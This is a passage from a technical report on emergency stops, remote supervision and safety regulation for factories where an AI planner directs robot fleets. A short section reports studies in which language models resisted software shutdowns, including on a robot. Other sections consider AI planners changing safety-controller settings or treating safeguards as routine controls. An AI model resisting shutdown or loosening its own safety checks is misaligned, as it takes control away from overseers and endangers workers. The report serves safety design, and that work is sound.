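The draft covers only links between a machine and an operator's control station. It does not cover radio messages from a gate switch or from a fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs and routes to the vehicles. The truck standard does not fill this gap. According to DIN's *ISO/DIS 3691-4:2026* (2026), the next edition applies to trucks with at least three wheels that stay stable without power, and excludes hazards related to the "supervisory function" and to self-evolving logic such as artificial intelligence.

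The American R15.08 series goes further on fleets. According to ANSI, Part 2, from 2023, covers groups of mobile robots that operate as one system, and Part 1, for manufacturers, dates from 2020 and was reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes. A3 (2026), the trade association that writes the series, published Part 3 in April. It covers the plants that use the robots, including how they should manage changes to the robots or the building.

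From January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require autonomous mobile machines to let a supervisor receive information from them remotely. HMS Networks treats safe remote stopping as part of this function. The Regulation also requires the machines to perform their safety functions themselves, even while they follow remote orders.

### A site with arms, vehicles and humanoids

Suppose the foundry has 20 casting arms, 100 battery vehicles that carry the castings away, and ten humanoids that pack them into boxes. A directing AI on a server in the building assigns the work. The table shows what happens to each type of robot if the mains fails, someone shuts down the server, or someone presses a radio stop.

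| Robot | Mains cut | Server shutdown | Radio stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Loses motor power, and the brakes close | Finishes its stored program, or keeps repeating it | No effect unless the arm's safety circuit has a receiver |
| Battery vehicle | Keeps driving while its radio link lasts | Finishes its route, then waits | Brakes and stops |
| Humanoid, control model on the server | Keeps its balance, but gets no commands if the server has also lost power | Gets no new commands, and its own software decides what it does | Stands, sits or falls, depending on its design |
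| Humanoid, control model on board | Keeps working while its radio link lasts | Keeps working | The same, if the stop does not rely on the on-board computer |

How a mains cut affects the mobile robots depends on the radio transmitter's power supply. If the transmitter runs from the mains, the run messages stop and every vehicle starts to brake 200 milliseconds later. If it has a backup battery, the vehicles keep driving after the lights go out. Beauchamp's experiments suggest that people react later to a robot in dim light. A plant that backs up its radio system should therefore have a signal that stops the fleet when the mains fails.

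Shutting down the server is the least reliable of the three. The arms may keep cycling for hours, because a program that repeats the same movements needs no planner. The shutdown also does not stop a humanoid whose onboard control model chooses its next task, and such a robot could continue until its battery ran out.

The radio stop works on that robot wherever its model runs, but only if the receiver acts on the drives or on a separate safety controller. In the Siemens cell, the stop message became a command to the walking software, so a fault in the on-board computer could have blocked it.

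Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, a page in the programming manual for its four-legged robot Spot, describes this kind of software stop. One or more computers have to keep sending check-in messages to the robot. The computers can tell it to cut motor power at once, or to try to stop and sit down first. Up to version 3.2, the robot would not power its motors unless someone had set up the service. Since version 3.3, an operator can run the robot without it.

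To stop the whole foundry with one button, the plant needs a safety controller that opens the arms' circuits and stops the run messages at the same moment. The humanoids also need either a stop that leaves them on the floor or safely seated, or room to fall.

### How operators stop their fleets

Amazon, which runs one of the largest fleets of mobile robots, says its Hercules drive unit makes key movement decisions itself while central planning software gives it overall direction. Hercules carries shelves of goods to workers, and a forward-facing camera helps it distinguish people from shelves and other robots.

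People rarely need to enter the area where these robots drive, but sometimes an item falls off a shelf. A worker quoted by Amazon puts on a radio vest, activates an access path and walks out to fetch the item. The robots recognise the vest and stop if they come too close. This is a protective stop because it happens without anyone pressing a button, and its span of control moves with the wearer.

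The vest's hardware manual lists separate "slow" and "stop" radios, each with a light that turns red if its self-test fails. Activation can take up to five seconds, and the wearer has to leave the active floor before restarting the vest. Amazon designs the system for 72,600 hours of service or ten years, enough for about 20 hours a day.

The worker's account suggests that the robots stop because they receive a signal from the vest. If so, they would keep running when they receive no signal, whereas robots that depend on run messages would stop, and they would not detect a vest with a dead radio. The self-tests reduce that risk, and the robot's camera is a second way to detect people. The manual gives no range, response time or failure rate, so an outsider can't judge how well the system works.

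Other suppliers describe the more usual design. FORT Robotics' *Wireless E-Stopping Improves Safety Around Warehouse Robots* describes a customer that keeps its mobile robots in a caged area. Each time someone opens the door, a radio link designed to PL d, category 3, sends a stop to every robot inside. FORT Robotics (2026) also launched a wireless stop that workers wear, arguing that fixed buttons are less effective when the machines move around. Both documents are advertising, and neither is evidence of how quickly a full cage of robots comes to rest.

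### When the fleet manager fails

The public record of fleet failures comes mostly from road and delivery vehicles, because passers-by film the failures. These vehicles differ from factory robots, but they also receive commands from a remote computer.

A machine can keep working without its server if it has already stored its instructions. *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc* (Soper, 2021) reports that during the December 2021 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, drivers who had already received their routes switched their phones to airplane mode and kept delivering, while drivers without routes stood idle. Similarly, vehicles with routes in memory would probably keep moving for some minutes after a server failure, while the rest of the fleet stood still.

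Amazon's warehouses also depend on AWS, and another outage there in October 2025 seems to have halted at least one. The only source is an online post, quoted by GeekWire, from an anonymous worker who had waited 10 hours "in case the system comes back at any moment", but it describes a real hazard. A robot that is waiting for a server has not made an emergency stop, and nothing prevents a new command from moving it. Anyone who walks in to clear a jam during such an outage faces the same danger as the technicians in the accident records, who died when a halted machine resumed.

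Other fleets stop where they are. On 31 March 2026, a "system failure" stopped at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, according to police statements reported by Reuters (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars did not pull over and that some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with passengers inside.

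A fleet can also stall because its human helpers can't keep up. When a power cut in December 2025 put out the traffic lights in much of San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars sometimes requested human confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow trucks were removing the cars for hours and that mobile networks had failed too. It warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews.

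Indoors, too, a passive stop halts each vehicle wherever it is, which may be in front of a fire door. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not impair functions such as the release of trapped people. A plant could meet this requirement by routing vehicles away from exits or by giving them a second or two to clear a marked zone before the brakes close, but that extra time would also delay the stop for anyone in a vehicle's way.

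A loss-of-signal stop does not react when a fleet receives wrong orders, because the messages still arrive on time and pass every check. Unless a vehicle's scanner detects an obstacle, the fleet keeps following those orders until somebody notices and presses a button. In late summer 2026, for example, several Coco delivery robots crowded onto one Chicago sidewalk. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports Coco's explanation that an error had made them change route simultaneously as they left their station.

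## Stops when AI directs the work and few people are present

When Coco delivery robots crowded onto a Chicago sidewalk, they were following wrong orders in front of passers-by. In a plant where an AI system assigns the work and few people are present, a similar mistake could continue for much longer. The plant's stop circuits can be the same as in any other factory, but the rules for them are based on assumptions about people and faults that may no longer hold.

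### What the rules assume about people and faults

| Assumption | Where the rules rely on it | What can differ when a directing AI assigns the work |
|---|---|---|
| Faults are random failures or human mistakes | Failure-rate calculations and design reviews | One wrong order can reach every robot at once |
| Misuse comes from predictable human behaviour | The designer's risk assessment | Software can use a machine in ways no worker would try |
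| A person notices the danger | The emergency stop | Nobody may be on the floor |
| A person resets the stop | ISO 13850's rules on reset | Remote software or a robot may be able to do it |

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains the safety requirements for machines. In the version published by the Council of the EU (2023), it defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour", and an operator as the person or people who install, run, clean or repair the machine. Neither definition covers an AI planner running on a server.

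The Regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", which would include attacks like the one in 2017, when intruders reached a petrochemical plant's safety controllers. But an AI that the owner installed to direct the work is hardly a third party, and it can give a dangerous order without malice.

### One wrong order, many robots

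The failure rates calculated for stop circuits cover only random faults, but a planner's error can affect all its machines at the same moment.

The foundry's 100 battery vehicles have emergency stops that only just meet PL c, and staff test them once a year. Each stop has a 1.3% chance of not working when needed, as calculated earlier. If the planner sends all 100 vehicles into an aisle where people are working and somebody stops the whole fleet, the chance that at least one keeps moving is about 73%. If the stops were as reliable as the two-channel STO circuit calculated earlier, that chance would be below 0.2%. A plant where one planner commands many machines therefore has a reason to buy better stops than each machine would need alone.

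A planner could also start using a safeguard as an ordinary control. Some driverless vehicles resume automatically after their scanner has stopped them, as the forklift in the 2015 accident did. A planner that optimises for speed might send vehicles to the loading dock at full speed and let the scanner stop them, because a gentle approach takes longer. If this made a vehicle's brakes close on moving wheels 100 times a day, the vehicle would reach a limit of 2,000 emergency stops, like Beckhoff's, in 20 days. A human programmer would probably hear the brakes slam and change the route. If no programmer is present, the safety controller could count scanner stops and hold any vehicle that exceeds a limit.

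Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise as a machine's behaviour evolves, and risks from machines working together. This helps, but it covers only changes in behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale, and a robot arm may well get a new planner from a different company years later.

### Who sees the emergency?

Some plants could run unlit because robots do nearly all the work. Annex III requires built-in lighting where its absence would cause a risk "despite ambient lighting of normal intensity", so this requirement is written for buildings with the lights on. The annex also requires appropriate lighting in maintenance areas.

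Robots cannot injure anyone in an empty plant. The remaining risk falls on the few people who go in to clear a jam or make a repair, like many of the workers in the accident records. They are also more likely to be alone. After the 1984 die-casting accident, the colleague at the next machine took 10 to 15 minutes to realise that something was wrong, and in an unstaffed plant there would be no colleague to notice. A wearable stop button would not help a worker who is unable to press it.

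The law relies less on a person pressing a button to stop vehicles. The emergency-stop clause in Annex III does not apply to a machine's travelling function, which has its own rules. An autonomous vehicle must stay inside an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. These are protective stops, which work equally well in an empty building if the sensors don't need light.

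The Regulation requires a human supervisor for autonomous mobile machines where relevant. The Council of the EU text defines the supervisor as "a person responsible", who watches from a distance and not all the time. The machine must alert this person to dangerous or unforeseen situations. Another clause requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so the law does not require anyone to watch screens for a whole shift.

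However, a supervisor who acts on alerts is slow. If it takes ten seconds to read an alert, find the right camera and press the stop, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 metres in that time. It would travel about 1 metre in the half second that the average volunteer needed in the Japanese button experiment. Several alerts at once lengthen the delay, as Waymo found when its cars sent too many requests during the San Francisco power cut. A vehicle that correctly carries out a wrong order may not raise an alert.

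Remote stops can still keep an accident from getting worse or happening again. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. A plant therefore has to stop its vehicles if it loses its link to the control room, even if the planner is running normally.

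### Who may release the stop?

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it. Annex III is less specific about who must act. An "appropriate operation" releases the emergency stop, and a "voluntary actuation" of a control restarts the machine. In automatic mode, a machine may restart after a stoppage without anyone intervening, if this causes no hazard.

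The clauses on resetting an emergency stop were written when only a person could walk up to the button and twist it. A humanoid robot could now do the same. Under Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation, only the supervisor, who must be a person, can remotely start an autonomous mobile machine through its supervisory function. Annex III has no matching rule for a fixed arm, so the plant's designer must decide who may reset it.

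Cost will push plants towards remote and then automatic resets. If each of the foundry's 130 robots has one emergency stop a month and nobody is on site, somebody has to travel there about four times a day. Resetting the robots from a control room would save those trips.

A person who resets a stop on site can first look into the cell. For someone resetting it remotely, a camera is an adequate substitute only if it covers every place where a person could be lying, including behind the conveyor. If the remote person relies instead on the AI planner's own report that the cell is clear, the human reset adds no check.

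A plant that wants only people to reset its stops can wire a key switch to the safety relay, put the switch outside the fence where the whole cell is visible, and leave the relay off the network. Staff have to carry the key, because a humanoid robot could turn one left in the switch. Technicians already do this in lockout, when they keep the key to the padlock on the main isolator.

### Who can change the safety settings?

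A safety controller's program sets the zones, speed limits and delays that determine when a robot stops. An AI system with access to the engineering software could change these settings during routine work. For example, if the plant's managers asked it to reduce false stops, it might set vehicles to stop after 30 missing radio messages instead of 10. This can be sensible on a network with long gaps, but a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second would travel 0.8 metres further before stopping, so someone has to check that the distance between vehicles and people still allows for it.

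Annex III prohibits changes to safety settings "generated by the machinery or related product or by operators" if they could lead to a hazard, including while the machine is learning. An AI directing the machine from a separate server is arguably none of these, but other clauses probably cover changes it makes. Connecting a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the manufacturer must protect safety-critical software against "accidental or intentional corruption", whoever causes it.

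The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. These records help investigators after an accident, but the log is only for national authorities that make a reasoned request.

A plant can prevent changes to the safety controller's program by keeping the controller off the planner's network and using a physical switch that blocks programming. If an AI system writes safety programs, a person should review and load them. This takes longer and requires the plant to keep someone who understands them.

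### Robots that repair robots

Robots could save the most lives in maintenance, because so many workers have died doing it. Part of the work is already done without people, since the German insurers' schedule for single brakes relies on an automatic test every shift. After a repair, the machine may not run until the brake has passed again. If a maintenance robot replaced a worn motor, that test would also check the robot's work.

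The danger is that a single AI system might fit the brake, choose the test torque and record the result. In the earlier example of a 150-kilogram axis, a brake that could not hold the load passed because the test pushed in the wrong direction. An AI system with that mistake in its software could repeat it on every robot in the plant. Separation helps here, as it does against a shared cause that disables both channels of an STO circuit. The engineers who designed the axis can set the test torque in the safety controller, where the maintenance system cannot change it.

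Emergency-stop buttons need somebody to press them. If a stop that just meets PL c goes untested for five years, the average chance that it does not work over that time rises from 1.3% to about 6%. A robot could press every button once a month while the safety controller checks that the drives lose torque. This would test the circuit, but not whether a person could reach the button. A worker in a staffed plant can move a pallet they find blocking a button, whereas a maintenance robot would need an instruction to check for obstructions.

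### Why the stops should carry over

Once safe torque off has cut the supply to the gate drivers, the motor produces no torque, whatever the planner has calculated. Even a more intelligent planner cannot restore that supply or release a spring-applied brake unless it has some route to the safety circuit.

The gate switch and the light curtain also work without human attention. If a directing AI replaces the scheduling program for a fenced arm with hardwired stops, the whole chain from sensor to gate driver stays the same. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers this arrangement as one of its three subjects, describing a safety function without AI that protects people from equipment under AI control. On this view, the plant only has to keep the safety function separate from the AI, as engineers have done with ordinary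 computers for decades.

### Why the circuit may not be enough

That argument covers only what happens after the stop signal arrives. Someone or something has to send the signal, and the circuit has to be intact. An AI directing the work can affect both without touching a gate driver. It may have the authority to postpone a brake test, order a cheaper replacement part or close a repair request as finished. People make these decisions today, sometimes badly, but other people are usually around to notice a burning smell or a bridged switch on a guard gate. The failure-rate calculation doesn't include these informal checks, so the calculated rate stays the same when the workers leave.

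The separation is also weaker on newer machines, such as the humanoid in the Siemens cell, whose stop relied on the robot's own walking software. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that language models sometimes resisted a shutdown that ran through software, including on a robot. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that unclear instructions explained the resistance in an earlier test without a robot. Either explanation is a reason to put the stop where the model cannot change it, because factory instructions will sometimes be unclear.

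Very little direct evidence supports either side. None of the accident series, brake tests or stopping measurements described earlier separates out plants where an AI system directed the robots, so nobody can use them to compare such plants with ordinary ones.

The argument that existing stop designs carry over to AI-directed work is convincing for the last few centimetres of the circuit, but the objections are convincing for almost everything before that. To find out which applies in a given plant, an inspector could trace every network route from the planner to the safety controller, ask who holds the reset keys, and check when someone last pressed each button.

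### An AI model inside the safety function

So far the AI has been outside the safety circuit, but some companies now put it inside. In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a set of computers, software and inspection services for robot safety. It includes the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, an open-source design that uses cameras on the building to control robots. NVIDIA describes a chain of four parts.

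| Part | What it does | Who or what determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Finds and tracks people and vehicles, and reports events such as someone entering a zone | AI models |
| Monitor | Flags blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the models learned from | Software that checks the AI's input |
| Event integrator | Combines the cameras' reports and discards late or uncertain ones | Rules that the developer can change |
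| Decision maker | Stops or slows a robot, or temporarily mutes its own safeguards | Fixed logic on a separate safety processor |

The AI determines whether a person is present, and fixed logic determines how the robot responds. The logic runs on a part of the chip that has its own power and clock and that NVIDIA describes as "SIL 3 capable". This separation protects the logic from a crash in the AI software, but if the cameras miss a worker, the logic will still act as if the area were empty.

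How much a missed person matters depends on whether the system can only add stops or can also mute a robot's safeguards. If it can only add stops, missing someone leaves the plant as safe as before, because the robot's own scanners still work. NVIDIA's main example of muting is a driverless forklift that keeps stopping while loading a trailer because its scanners mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the forklift is inside and the cameras find nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's own safeguards. It turns them back on as soon as a worker enters. If the cameras miss someone, that person may be near a forklift whose safeguards are still muted.

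Suppose workers walk into the loading area ten times an hour, and every missed entry counts as a dangerous failure. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the system must miss fewer than one entry in ten million. To show this with 95% confidence by observation alone, the plant would need about 30 million entries without a miss, which would take some 340 years at one loading dock. In practice, several cameras see each person for many seconds, so a single missed frame matters little. NVIDIA also supplies simulated camera images, which can provide many test cases quickly, but these tests are informative only to the extent that the simulated workers, clothing and lighting resemble the real ones.

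The monitor handles failures that are visible in the image, such as a light going out or steam covering a lens. It raises an alert, and the forklift's own safeguards come back on. An unlit plant would therefore benefit little from the system if it used ordinary cameras. The monitor may be less useful when the image is clear but the model fails to recognise a crouching person.

The event integrator passes on only events above a high confidence threshold, which suits a report that the area is empty. For a report that someone has entered, a high threshold reduces false stops but makes slow or missed detection more likely. A safer design would require strong evidence to mute the safeguards and only weak evidence to restore them. Developers can customise these rules, so a particular installation may do better or worse than the example.

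The approach does address a weakness of sensors on the vehicle. A camera on the wall might have seen the worker who died under the forks in the 2015 accident, and the system could have kept the forks still until he moved away.

### What inspectors have examined

NVIDIA's customer page *Robot Safety* refers to "functional safety AI agents", which could suggest that the AI itself has passed a safety assessment. The claims in the company's more detailed accounts from June 2026 are narrower.

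| Item | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core software | TÜV SÜD had inspected them against ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles |
| Robot computer, Halos operating software and sensor link | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting them for readiness for certification |
| Trailer-loading example | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept |
| Agility's humanoid Digit, with Halos parts | Inspection planned, before final certification by an outside body |

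A concept inspection examines a design, such as the Texas Instruments STO circuit that TÜV SÜD inspected. It does not cover a working dock with its own cameras, people and changes to the rules. NVIDIA's product page *Robotics Safety* calls the operating software "safety-certified", but for the robot computer it refers readers to current outside documents that explain what an assessment covers. Buyers should ask for those documents.

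NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory accredited by the American body ANAB. The laboratory checks how partners have built Halos into their products, and the partners take its certificate to an agency such as TÜV for the final decision. Certification should take less time because the platform need not be assessed again, but an error in the platform's assessment could affect every product built on it. The trade fair organiser Hannover Messe's *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era* (2026) rightly points out that NVIDIA has announced an architecture, tools and a testing framework, not a "magic safety guarantee".

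### Guidance for AI in safety functions

The forklift system is an example of another subject in the ISO/IEC report, AI inside a safety function. The report also covers AI that helps design safety functions, and Halos already provides an example. NVIDIA offers two "agent skills" that let a developer use a single prompt to have an AI agent build and start the camera system, which another AI model then runs.

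A technical report gives guidance and sets no requirements. The report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still in preparation. The comment period on the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. According to the British standards body BSI, the series keeps the report's three subjects and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. NVIDIA says it has a leading role in writing the series, so a company that sells AI safety systems is helping to set the guidance for them, as Agility is with the humanoid standard.

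### The Machinery Regulation on machines that learn

The EU rules are firmer, and two of them come close to setting a fixed limit on an AI that directs the work. Manufacturers must establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, before sale. A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must also not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A safety controller can enforce the movement limit by cutting the torque when an arm leaves its zone. The task limit is harder to enforce because, if the manufacturer defines a humanoid's task as packing castings, a safety controller has no simple way to detect that the robot is throwing them instead.

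The system must also record how its safety software reached its decisions and keep the data for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six product categories that always need assessment by an outside body, including safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation does not explicitly define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms, and thinks the term covers more than many technologists assume. If it covers only models that keep learning in use, the maker of a camera system with a frozen model could avoid the compulsory assessment, but if it covers anything trained by machine learning, nearly every AI safeguard would need one. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI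 safety gap* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that the Regulation does not describe how to certify such systems.

The Machinery Regulation was originally due to apply from 14 January 2027, but a correction moved the date to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, made a larger change when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Without it, AI safety functions in machinery could have fallen directly under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act as well as the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new text, which requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These include requirements on data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

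Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk body, reports that no harmonised machinery standards for AI exist yet, but that the requirements of Annex III still apply in full. A separate proposal on digital documents, described in the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications* (2026), had passed the committee stage in February 2026.

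Trade unionists object to the delay. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine an AI braking system on a forklift that fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record to help the driver or a safety representative find out why. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Their example fits the Regulation closely, because the decision records it requires, like the software log, are only for the authorities. Their argument is weaker if they mean that workers will have no protection before 2028, since the rules on learning machines, corrupted software and emergency stops apply from January 2027.

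The new requirements may not apply to the AI that directs the work. According to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in machinery counts as high-risk only if it serves as a safety component and the machine belongs to a category that already requires outside assessment. Safety components include AI whose failure could endanger people, and some manufacturers can opt out of outside assessment by following harmonised standards. AI that only automates or optimises work does not count, and the UK government expects few machines to qualify. A planner that assigns jobs to fenced robot arms would probably be excluded, and the better the arms' own stops are, the more strongly its maker can argue that a planning error endangers nobody.
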